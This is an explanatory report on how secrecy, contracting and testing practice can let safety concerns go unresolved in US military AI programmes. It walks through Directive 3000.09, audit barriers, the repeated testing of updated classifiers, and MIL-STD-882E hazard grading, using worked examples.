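# Whether secrecy lets safety concerns be sidelined in military AI development

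## What it means for a safety concern to be sidelined

Military AI includes weapons that choose their own targets, software that recommends targets to an officer, and chatbots that help with paperwork. All of it can fail, sometimes in ways its builders didn't foresee, and some failures can kill people. Armed forces therefore test these systems, ask lawyers to review the weapons among them, and have officials sign off on the remaining risks. They do most of this out of public view, so when a tester warns that a system may fail, outsiders can seldom tell whether anyone dealt with the warning.

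The United States publishes most of the available evidence. The US Department of Defense, also called the Pentagon, has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and both names appear in its recent documents.

### Three kinds of military AI

The best-known kind is the autonomous weapon, which the Pentagon defines as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target) deployed in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly find, choose and attack a target with no link to an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, attacks only targets or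 specific groups of targets that an operator has picked.

Whether a drone is an autonomous weapon depends on rules as well as engineering. The American company Anduril sells a drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A change in operating procedure could turn much the same aircraft into an autonomous weapon.

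Decision support is software that sifts intelligence and sensor data and offers a human decision-maker a list of targets or courses of action. The standard American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which has reportedly incorporated Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. A person still authorises the strike. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that this human approval is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the software has already narrowed the choices before the person sees them and because people under time pressure check its output less. The Pentagon says that a human stays in the loop for every critical decision, which can be true even if the human's approval is a weak safeguard.

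General-purpose language models on military networks are the newest kind of military AI. The Pentagon has added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its GenAI.mil platform, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The danger depends more on how a model is used than on the product itself. A model that invents a figure in a draft budget is a nuisance, but the same kind of error is more serious when the model is summarising intercepted messages for a targeting cell.

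### From requirement to update

A weapon normally starts as a requirement, a document in which a military service, such as the Army, writes down what it needs the system to do and under what conditions. The service's senior leaders approve it. The requirement matters a good deal for safety because testers later measure the system against it. If it doesn't mention dust, a tester may have no duty to test for problems in dust.

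Next, in development testing, the contractor and the programme office (the team that manages the purchase) check whether the system meets its specification, and the programme manager decides whether it is ready to move on. Then, in operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions. The service's test agency runs these trials, and for larger programmes the Pentagon's test office, which is independent of the programmes, oversees them. Neither the agency nor the test office decides whether the troops get the system.

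The service's lawyers judge whether a weapon is lawful, for instance whether its users can aim it at a military target and spare civilians. They may review it before, during and after testing. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend mandatory legal review for decision-support systems as well. A chatbot for office work gets no weapons review.

An acquisition official, usually in the service, then decides to buy the system and release it to units, and commanders decide when to use it. Later updates matter more for AI than for artillery shells because a new version of the software can behave differently from the one that passed the tests. Since 8 September 2026, a Pentagon instruction has required a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software, as MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. Development teams must also record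 the models and significant datasets they used to write or test software.

The people who decide are changing too. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a division of labour in which a small Pentagon office handles development testing, a joint task force handles operational testing, training and deployment, and the services do most of the buying. A body that both tests and deploys a system is less independent in judging the results than a separate tester would be.

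A memorandum on counter-drone systems that Hegseth signed on 28 September gives lawyers ten days to finish a weapon review once they have the information they need. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, but somebody must still judge whether moving a system from a wet climate to a desert is a material change. Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected version of the memorandum in November.

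### Sidelining and what resembles it

A safety concern is a stated reason to think that a system may fail, cause unintended harm or lend itself to misuse. It counts as sidelined when someone raised it, or a required check would have found it, and the programme dropped it even though nobody had answered it and nobody with the authority to accept the risk had knowingly done so. The definition includes concerns that a required check would have found because a programme could otherwise avoid sidelining a concern by skipping the check.

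Suppose an army is buying a drone with a classifier, a program that labels vehicles in the camera image as tanks or civilian lorries. In heavy dust the classifier becomes much less accurate and starts to label lorries as tanks. The four versions of this case below show how the definition applies.

- The testers run every check that the rules demand, including flights in dust at the test range, and the classifier passes. Months later it fails abroad, in a finer dust than the range has. Nobody sidelined anything; the required checks missed the problem. An investigator could confirm this by setting the approved test plan beside the test report and seeing that the dust flights took place.
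- The dust flights go badly and a tester files a deficiency report. The contractor retrains the classifier on dusty images, the testers fly again, and the error rate falls to within the limit. The programme has answered the concern. The closed deficiency report, with the data from the second round of flights attached, would establish that.
- The flights go badly and there is no time for a fix. The official with authority over a risk of that size reads the error rates, decides that the troops need the drone anyway, and signs, perhaps with an order not to fly it in dust storms. This is risk acceptance, and the evidence is the signed decision.
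- The flights go badly, a tester files a deficiency report, and the programme is already late. The manager strikes the remaining dust flights from the schedule. The final summary covers performance in clear air, and the drone goes to the troops. No one fixed the problem and no one signed for it. Only here has the programme sidelined the concern.

No single document would prove the last case. An investigator would need the open deficiency report, and would then have to search the programme's files and find neither a fix nor a signature accepting the risk. A leaked test report full of dust failures would not be enough, because the same report would exist if the contractor had fixed the classifier or an official had accepted the risk. Proving that a concern was sidelined therefore takes wider access than proving that it was fixed or accepted. Even after a thorough search, an investigator could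 wrongly conclude that no decision was made because the record of it is missing.

A waiver is formal permission to skip a requirement that would otherwise apply. Whether it sidelines a safety concern depends largely on what its signer knew. Suppose an official waives the dust flights to save time, and nobody has told her that dust might confuse the classifier. She has accepted a missing test, but she has not knowingly accepted a drone that attacks lorries. The concern still counts as sidelined under the definition above, because the check was required until she waived it and would have found the problem. If the waiver request had described the hazard, and she had been authorised to accept it, her signature would have been a risk acceptance.

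The word "sidelined" also carries less blame than it may seem to, because it describes a fault in how people handled a warning, whether or not anybody got hurt. A manager can sideline a concern that later turns out to be groundless, and an official who openly accepts a risk can be badly wrong without having sidelined anything.

An incident is an event in which an AI system's failure or unintended behaviour contributed to harm. If the drone attacks a lorry in the dust and kills the driver, that is an incident. If an operator notices the mistake and calls off the attack, it is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the current presidential order on AI in national security, uses "incident" differently. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded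 performance or lost data in AI systems, whether the cause is a malfunction or an attack. That definition centres on the condition of the system. A classifier that misclassifies lorries as tanks at the error rate its testers recorded has not degraded, so the driver's death might fall outside the definition.

### Three audiences

Whether anyone could trace the dust problem depends on who is looking. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, distinguishes internal transparency, meaning what a military's own operators can know about how a system works, from external transparency, meaning openness to anyone else. She expects armed forces to favour internal transparency, partly because an enemy could use details about a system to corrupt its data or interfere with it. To judge whether secrecy lets safety concerns be sidelined, we also need to distinguish between outsiders, because a legislature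 can receive secret information that the public cannot.

A programme or policy can be open to one of these audiences and closed to another. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on how US forces choose targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story, the doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The document is unclassified and lays out official procedure for the armed forces, but the newest edition the public could get was from 2018 until Bloomberg's reporters saw a copy.

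The legislature sits in between. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published its findings in October. Readers outside government learned how those officials had answered as a group. That is much more than they usually learn, but an audit of this kind does not give them access to the projects' test files.

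Information does not always flow freely inside the military either. In a memorandum of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg complained that outdated classification procedures were trapping vital data in "stovepipes", channels that keep one part of an organisation from seeing what another part knows. A unit about to fly the drone in a desert might never see the report on the dust flights. AI systems can also be opaque without any secrecy. Marijan explains that people often cannot work out how a deep neural network reached a given output, even with full access to the network.

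### Directive 3000.09 and the Responsible AI tenets

A check is "required" only if some rule requires it. For autonomous weapons, the main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which was first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It assigns responsibility for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons, and part of its stated purpose is to make failures less likely and less damaging. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level varies with the situation.

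Under the directive's most distinctive check, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless it falls under a specific exemption, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon technology programme. The 2023 edition added a flowchart of the decisions and a working group to support the reviewers, but no major new limits, experts told Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that certain high-ranking officials can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson's reported statement in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the process. Perhaps no weapon had qualified, or officials had read the exemptions generously. Outsiders cannot easily find out, since a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department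 could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

Rosen and Anderson-Samways stress that the directive does not cover decision support. If an officer used the classifier only to get a list of suggested targets, the directive would not require a senior review.

The White House memorandum that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the new version every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* observes that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and a newer edition may differ from the 2023 rules set out above.

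The Responsible AI tenets apply to military AI more broadly but are less binding. A Pentagon memorandum of May 2021 lists six: governance, warfighter trust, a responsible product and acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a responsible AI ecosystem, and an AI workforce. They call for oversight across the department, requirements that take AI's risks into account, testing and real-time monitoring, trained staff, and cooperation with allies on shared norms. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO audit, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the document is a memo and "not a department instruction", though the department has signalled that its staff should carry it out. This affects how sidelining is defined. If a programme's staff skip monitoring that only the tenets recommend, and so never learn about the dust, they have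 ignored good advice but have not skipped a required check.

There is no clear sign that the Pentagon rewrote the tenets in 2026, but the policy around them has changed. On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets this order as implying a reassessment of earlier restraints. The June memorandum doesn't mention the tenets, but it orders agencies to align all relevant policies with it, and those could include the tenets. The GAO still measured projects against the six tenets in its October report.

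## Why military AI programmes are hard to audit

An auditor tracing what happened to a warning about dust in a military drone programme would have to learn that the programme exists, gain access to it, obtain its files, repeat its tests and publish the results. Secrecy can stop her at any of these steps. The one keeping the secret may be a contractor, with evidence that the Pentagon has never seen. Some of the difficulty also comes from machine learning itself and would remain even if she could read every file.

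### Learning that the programme exists

Most US agencies have to tell the public what they use AI for. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies, sets the rules. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required each agency to submit an inventory of its AI uses by December 2025 and post a public version the following month. Agencies must list AI embedded in larger systems as well as stand-alone products. For systems in full operation that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, they must also state whether anyone tested the system before deployment and whether anyone reviewed it independently.

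The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the public inventory of federal AI uses, and civilian agencies can leave out AI that is part of a national security system. In its *Statement on DoD's Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024), the Department of Defense said that the Advancing American AI Act exempted it, but that it kept an internal inventory anyway. FedScoop reported that the public inventory for 2025 has about 3,600 entries, none of them from the Pentagon.

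GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, shows the effect of the exemption. The auditors selected civilian projects from public inventories and news reports, but to select military ones they had to work with officials from two Pentagon offices and review a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities. A university researcher could have used the same public sources but would not have had the access needed to start selecting military projects.

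The number of military AI projects is uncertain. The GAO's October survey put it at more than 300. A 2026 study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, cites a figure of more than 800 in 2023, counting only unclassified spending (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*). Perhaps the two counts used different definitions of a project or of AI. Without a reliable total, an auditor can't tell what share of the projects she has found.

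Some military AI is hard to find because it is part of a larger system. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, but Toh and Ayoub point out that this figure includes the cost of whole drones and leaves out AI in many other weapons and surveillance systems. The Army's Cyclops software, one of the GAO's 13 cases, uses computer vision to improve targeting on a new infantry combat vehicle, the XM-30, so someone searching a budget for AI might see only the vehicle.

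Suppliers sometimes add AI that the buyer did not order. The General Services Administration, which buys for other civilian agencies, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot, though the agency had never set a requirement for one. That chatbot is unlikely to hurt anybody, but if a military supplier added a targeting feature in the same way, testers would have no written requirement to measure it against.

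Contract databases record basic transactions but give few details about what a contract is for or whether the supplier met the specification. They omit classified contracts, and when the government buys through a reseller, they may not name the company that built the software. Toh and Ayoub found that between 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon removed entries for contracts covering drone and satellite surveillance and an intelligence-sharing system.

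### Gaining access

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a certain level of classification. To see a particular file, she must also have a "need to know", meaning that whoever controls the file agrees that her work requires it. An auditor with a top-secret clearance may therefore be unable to get a test report classified only as secret.

The most sensitive work takes place in special access programmes, often called compartments, which admit only named people and apply stricter rules than the classification level requires. Officials won't acknowledge that some of these programmes exist. Compartments can also split the expertise that an audit needs, since an engineer cleared to examine a drone may not have clearance for the intelligence images used to train its classifier. Legislators and government auditors have means of access to these programmes that academics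 and journalists lack.

People outside government can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The act exempts properly classified records, records that another statute protects, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and internal advice that precedes a decision. The exemption for internal advice could cover a memo in which a tester argues for delaying a drone.

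Companies often sell AI to the Pentagon through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. Another protective statute in the U.S. Code prevents anyone from using FOIA to compel the release of proposals, confidential business plans or technical information that a company submitted while seeking such an agreement. This protection lasts for five years after the Pentagon receives the material, and a supplier could replace its model many times in that period.

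The Pentagon has asked Congress for wider exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act. In 2018 it sought one for unclassified tactics, techniques and procedures, and for rules of engagement, whose release could give an adversary a military advantage. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), the Supreme Court had in 2011 narrowed the exemption the Pentagon used to rely on, and Congress had rebuffed or ignored the Pentagon's earlier requests. A more recent Pentagon proposal, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, would let the Secretary of Defense withhold some sensitive but unclassified material, known as "controlled unclassified information", by written determination. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns against government secrecy, objects that the existing exemptions are enough and that the department already overuses the "controlled" marking.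 If Congress adopted the proposal, officials could withhold some test reports without having to justify classifying them.

### Obtaining the evidence

If the programme office lets an auditor in, she will want the model, the data that trained it, the test images and a log of the errors. The Pentagon may have none of these, or may have them under conditions that stop it from sharing them. Its rights depend on who paid for the development, whether the product is commercial, and the terms of the contract.

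The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs the part of Maven that searches imagery for possible targets. Its officials told the GAO that they had struggled to decide, before signing contracts, which data rights they needed. Lawyers, programme staff and contracting staff met for two days to discuss this, and afterwards the officials still wanted more training. The Pentagon had first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to get it quickly, and the officials found they couldn't hold suppliers to account for what they delivered each week. The officials have since written more specific terms on data ownership and are adding performance requirements to later contracts. Maven is among the Pentagon's best-known AI programmes, so smaller ones may well have weaker contracts.

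Asking suppliers to explain themselves has not worked very well either. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, gave its suppliers worksheets with questions such as how they measured performance and how they would stop someone from manipulating the model. In a 2022 review, the unit found that suppliers tended to leave out sensitive information and sometimes basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check the answers and depended on suppliers to monitor themselves. Toh and Ayoub add that the unit removed its guidelines from its website in 2025 and that it is unclear whether anyone still follows them.

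Other transaction agreements make oversight depend more on individual negotiators. Ordinary federal contracts come with standard clauses, some of which let the government see the contractor's costs. In an other transaction agreement, officials must decide which protections to include. This flexibility attracts companies that don't usually work for the government and worry about their intellectual property. The Pentagon's spending through such agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. About half of the agreements go to consortia, groups of companies that bid together, and the public can't always learn who the members are or how they divide the money. A careful official could use the same flexibility to demand more test data than an ordinary contract would provide,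 but auditors can't count on officials doing so.

Toh and Ayoub describe the result as a "triple black box". They add the supplier's proprietary information to what the legal scholar Ashley Deeks called a "double black box", the use of opaque AI inside secretive national security agencies. Even with a clearance to see the government's secrets and a better contract to see the supplier's, an auditor would still have a model that nobody can fully explain.

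Sometimes the evidence is missing because nobody wrote it down. Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian body, found that a model for assessing disaster damage was poor at distinguishing types of dwelling. They told the supplier but kept no record of the problem, and the agency went on using the supplier. The GAO found that the Pentagon also had no requirement to collect lessons from its AI purchases systematically. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) explains how to decide which AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. Agencies that keep logs for that reason may also preserve the evidence auditors need.

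### Repeating the tests

An auditor with full clearance and every file still has no standard set of tests to run. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards body, told the GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests don't yet exist because AI products vary so much. The auditor therefore has to try to repeat the programme's own tests and judge whether they were the right ones.

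Even with full access to a deep neural network, an auditor can't tell how it will label an unfamiliar lorry, because its behaviour comes from a huge number of learned values rather than rules she could read. One partial remedy is to build a simpler model, such as a short decision tree, that imitates the network's outputs. She can read this model, but it only approximates the network, and Marijan notes that some scholars call what such methods provide an "ersatz understanding".

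So the auditor has to test the model on many cases, especially if she is looking for rare errors. Suppose she wants to show that the classifier mistakes fewer than one lorry in 1,000 for a tank. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no mistakes in *n* independent trials would be 0.999 to the power *n*, which drops below 5 per cent only when *n* reaches about 3,000. She would therefore need to test about 3,000 lorries without a mistake to make her claim with 95 per cent confidence. The trials also have to be independent, so she couldn't count a thousand video frames of one lorry on one afternoon as a thousand trials.

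The trials must also resemble the war in which troops will use the drone, but realistic data are scarce. Armies have few pictures of an enemy's newest vehicles, and fewer still in snow, in smoke or half hidden by rubble. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in snow, while soldiers managed 84 per cent. In 2021 an Air Force target-recognition system detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time in footage from an angle its training had not covered. Newer models may do much better, but these figures show how much a test result can depend on the conditions of the test. Marijan cites experts who would restrict a system to the settings in which it has been tested and require a new certification for any other. A reconnaissance system proven in Ukraine would then need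 fresh tests before an army used it in a desert.

A classifier has to cope with enemies who deliberately try to fool it, as well as with conditions such as dust. Marijan quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay as saying that adversaries have reason to push a conflict in directions for which the AI has no training. An army might measure an error rate accurately in March and find it badly wrong in June, even with the same software in the same place, because the enemy has begun to cover its tanks with something new.

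The error rate that matters most also depends on how readily operators defer to automated output, a habit called automation bias. The Lavender system scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. According to press investigations that Toh and Ayoub cite, some Israeli analysts checked its recommendations against one piece of human intelligence instead of the customary two, and others accepted them with no corroboration. The Israeli military has stressed that its analysts verify such intelligence against other sources. If the reports are right, the same software would have produced different rates of wrongful targeting depending on which analysts used it.

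An auditor can also measure the wrong thing accurately. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) describes a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons onto them, but never takes account of civilians nearby. It would score well on a test of target recognition, but that test would not show whether an attack was proportionate, which the law requires a commander to consider.

Updates can also make a sound test result out of date. In an invented example, a drone's classifier must label no more than 3 per cent of civilian lorries as tanks. Testers run version 1 on pictures of 2,000 different civilian lorries, and it labels 40 of them, or 2 per cent, as tanks. Allowing for chance, the true rate for lorries like these probably lies between 1.5 and 2.7 per cent, so the classifier passes. Operators then review the mistakes and catch 80 per cent of them, leaving 8 lorries they would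 have approved for attack.

A few months later the contractor retrains the classifier to recognise tanks under camouflage nets. The contractor tests version 2 on pictures of tanks, finds that it recognises more of them than before, and sends it to the troops. Nobody retests it on the 2,000 lorries. If they had, it would have labelled 100 of them as tanks, mostly those under tarpaulins. After months of seeing mostly correct labels, the operators now catch only half of the mistakes.

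| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lorries labelled as tanks, out of 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 100 (5%) |
| Share of these mistakes that operators catch | 80% | 50% |
| Lorries that operators would approve for attack | 8 | 50 |

The number of lorries wrongly approved for attack has risen about sixfold, because the model makes 2.5 times as many mistakes and the operators let through 2.5 times as large a share of them. An auditor who reran only the software would miss the operators' contribution.

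When version 2 went to the troops, the Army lost its grounds for claiming that the classifier in use met the 3 per cent limit and that operators catch four mistakes in five. Any legal review or risk acceptance that relied on those numbers needed to be reconsidered. This would be true even if version 2 were better than version 1, because nobody had measured it on lorries. The finding that version 1 made 40 mistakes on the test pictures still holds, as do the tests of the airframe and camera if the update didn't change them. The testers can also reuse the 2,000 pictures, provided that the contractor hasn't trained on them. For the same reason, OMB recommends that agencies keep their test data away from suppliers.

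An auditor who arrives after a model has been updated needs a copy of the version that was tested to confirm the original result. If the model runs on the supplier's servers and the supplier has deleted that version, she can't repeat the test.

Marijan argues that militaries should re-evaluate a system after every update. If the software changes every few weeks, repeating a full set of flights with operators each time is probably unrealistic, but rerunning stored pictures takes little effort. The General Services Administration already does something similar with chatbots, running leading models through the same tests to track their results over time. A programme could rerun the pictures after every update and repeat the flights when the results change, or when the operators have had time to change their habits.

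### Publishing the results

An auditor who has used classified files can't publish until officials have checked her draft for secrets, and those officials may work for the department she has audited. They have good reason to remove some of her findings. If she reported that a system mistakes lorries under tarpaulins for tanks, an enemy could use covered lorries as decoys. If she reported which camouflage nets still hide a tank from the system, the enemy would know which nets to buy. A weakness might also remain in later versions, or appear in other systems that share the same underlying model.

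Enemies also find weaknesses by experiment. AI-guided drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine proved easy to defeat with fairly basic jamming, which the Russians could try without seeing a published audit. The case for secrecy is therefore strongest when the enemy hasn't found a weakness and the army can't yet fix it.

The case for secrecy is much weaker for facts about procedure. Error rates by weather, range or type of camouflage are sensitive, and so is a list of the conditions that testers skipped, because an enemy who learns that a drone was never tested in snow knows where to look for weaknesses. But an enemy gains little from learning that a required test took place, that the testers were independent of the contractor, or that officials granted 14 waivers across the whole department last year. Some procedural facts do need protection. A test can't be disclosed if the programme's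 existence is secret, and a waiver for one named drone, issued the week before it goes abroad, might reveal a good deal. Publishing only combined figures for many programmes would deal with most such cases.

Under the civilian rules, an agency that waives a safety requirement for an AI system must publish a summary of the waiver and its justification. Even if the agency keeps the system off its public inventory, it must publish how many requirements it waived for that system. Agencies also can't leave a system off the inventory to hide inefficiency or violations of the law, or to avoid embarrassment.

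The duty to publish waivers exempts only the intelligence agencies, so it covers the Pentagon, but it probably misses the systems that matter most here. It applies to waivers of OMB's rules for AI outside national security, and OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) includes a note that other policies govern AI in national security systems. The Pentagon would therefore have to publish a waiver for a hospital scheduling tool, but probably not one for a targeting system. In late 2024, under an earlier version of the rules, the Pentagon announced that it had no waivers to report. It's hard to see how that announcement helped an enemy, but the public learned little from it, since a department can have no waivers because its programmes met the requirements or because the requirements didn't apply to them.

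Under the 2024 presidential memorandum on national security AI, agencies had to keep inventories of their high-impact uses but didn't have to show them to Congress or the public. Toh and Ayoub propose that the Pentagon publish unclassified summaries of its inventories, covering how it uses each system, whether it has tested the system adequately, and what part contractors play. There are precedents for limited disclosure in more dangerous fields. Marijan notes that some nuclear states have disclosed roughly how many warheads they have without explaining how to defeat them.

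No major military power publishes enough for an outsider to audit its AI programmes. The United States releases its main directives, much of its budget, many of its contracts, the GAO's audits and an annual unclassified report from the Pentagon's test office. The United Kingdom has published JSP 936, its defence ministry's internal directive on dependable AI. British freedom-of-information law exempts material whose release would harm defence, but officials must weigh that harm against the public interest in releasing it. Britain also reviews whether new weapons are lawful, but it doesn't routinely publish the reviews.

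Israel has acknowledged using "modern data technologies" to find possible targets but denies that its AI selects them without human involvement. It has released little about how the systems work, and most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from journalists. China has submitted papers on military AI to the United Nations and takes part in international summits on the subject, but it is not known to publish anything like the GAO's audits or the test office's reports. Foreign researchers use procurement notices that China's armed forces post online to try to work out what the forces buy.

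International commitments have not opened military AI programmes to outside audit. The American-led political declaration on military AI of 2023, which 54 states had endorsed by early 2025, calls for methods, data sources and documentation that each state's own defence personnel can audit. It has no similar provision for outside auditors.

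## How a concern can lose out inside a programme

An auditor who got inside an American weapon programme would find many of its safety decisions in one log, which lists each hazard with a grade and a signature. The programme's own engineers estimate the grade, which determines how senior the signer has to be. A concern can therefore lose out even when everybody follows the log's rules. It can also lose out because nobody enters it in the log.

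### Grading a hazard and signing for it

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, sets the rules for the log. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists an amended edition from September 2023 as current. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the amendments added civilian harm to the standard's definitions and to its examples of requirements that a programme must identify. None of the changes she lists alters the grading tables.

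The procedure starts when someone identifies a hazard, meaning a condition that could lead to unintended death, injury or damage, and enters it in the log. The contractor and the government must both have access to the log, and the government gets broad rights to its data. A supplier therefore has less scope to withhold the log than to withhold a model or its training data.

Engineers then grade how bad an accident could be. A hazard is catastrophic if it could kill someone, permanently and totally disable someone, or cause a loss of $10 million or more. It is critical if it could leave someone with a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. A marginal hazard could make someone miss a day or more of work, and a negligible one could cause only lesser injuries.

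Next they grade how likely the accident is over the life of one item, such as a single drone. The standard describes the probability levels in words, and an appendix gives example figures. Severity and probability together determine the risk level.

| Chance over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
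| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The programme has to look for ways to reduce the risk before anyone accepts it. The best remedy is a design that removes the hazard, followed by design changes that only reduce it, then safety devices and warnings, and finally procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for catastrophic and critical hazards. For example, if a classifier mistakes lorries for tanks in dust storms, an order not to fly in them would be a poor remedy by itself.

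An official must accept any remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it, and the Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets out which official. Only the acquisition executive, the service's top buying official, can accept a high risk. A programme executive officer, who typically oversees several related programmes, can accept a serious risk, and the programme manager can accept a medium or low one. A representative of the troops who will use the system must also formally agree to any serious or high risk.

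### Regrading a hazard from occasional to remote

The drone with the faulty classifier could kill a lorry driver, which makes that hazard catastrophic. Suppose the same drone lands by camera, and in dust its software sometimes fails to see a soldier standing on the landing spot. The engineers judge that the rotors could take off a finger but wouldn't kill anyone. Losing a finger is a permanent partial disability, so this second hazard is critical.

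To grade the probability, the engineers estimate that one landing in 10 takes place in dust, that a soldier stands too close in one landing in 100, and that in dust the software misses that soldier one time in 20. If these are independent and every miss causes an injury, the chance of an injury per landing is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. A drone makes about 100 landings in its life, so the chance over its life is about one in 200. That counts as "occasional", which makes a critical hazard a serious risk, so the programme executive officer has to sign and the troops' representative has to agree.

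The programme office then revises one number, without changing how likely the software is to miss a soldier in dust. It now assumes that units will mostly avoid flying in dust, so that only one landing in 100 is dusty. The estimated chance over a drone's life falls to one in 2,000, which is "remote", and the risk level drops to medium, so the programme manager can now sign alone.

The revision may well be right. If the Army is sending the drones to a wet country and the office has checked the weather records, the lower grade is more accurate. But if the drones are going to a desert and nobody checked, the manager has accepted a risk above his authority. The log would look the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to check the estimate of dusty landings before treating the manager's signature as proof of a valid risk acceptance.

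The choice of unit can also change an accident's probability rating. According to the appendix, a programme can count accidents per item, per flight hour, per missile firing or in other ways. If the office counted per landing, the original estimate of one in 20,000 would already be "remote", with no change to any assumption. Programmes have to document the figures they use. Air Force slides in the archive of NDIA (2014), an American defence-industry association, also allow programme offices to add only numbers that fit the standard's wording. That wording refers to the life of an item, so a careful reviewer ought to notice a switch to landings.

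The "remote" band covers a factor of a thousand, while the bands just above it each cover a factor of ten. A hazard with a chance of one in 1,100 therefore gets the same grade as one with a chance of one in 900,000, and a programme manager who wants to avoid a senior signature needs an estimate only slightly below one in 1,000. According to slides on the standard's history, also held by NDIA, a committee chose the numbers and had too few levels to go down by a factor of ten each time.

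If the office regraded the likelihood of the hazard to lorry drivers from occasional to remote, the risk would also drop from high to serious, because the hazard is classed as catastrophic. A programme executive officer could then sign off on the risk instead of the acquisition executive.

### Why learned systems leave more room for discretion

Testers would need to fly about 3,000 drones to the end of their lives without an injury to show directly that the chance of one is below one in 1,000, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 lorries. No programme will do that before deciding whether to field the drone. Engineers instead calculate the chance by multiplying estimates, and a modest change to one estimate can change the grade.

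For hardware, engineers can draw on experience of similar parts. An engine maker knows roughly how often its bearings wear out. For a software function, the standard says the probability of failure is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data. When a programme has no suitable figures, its engineers must use the descriptions in the table to decide whether an accident is "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item" or "unlikely, but possible", and two honest engineers could easily disagree.

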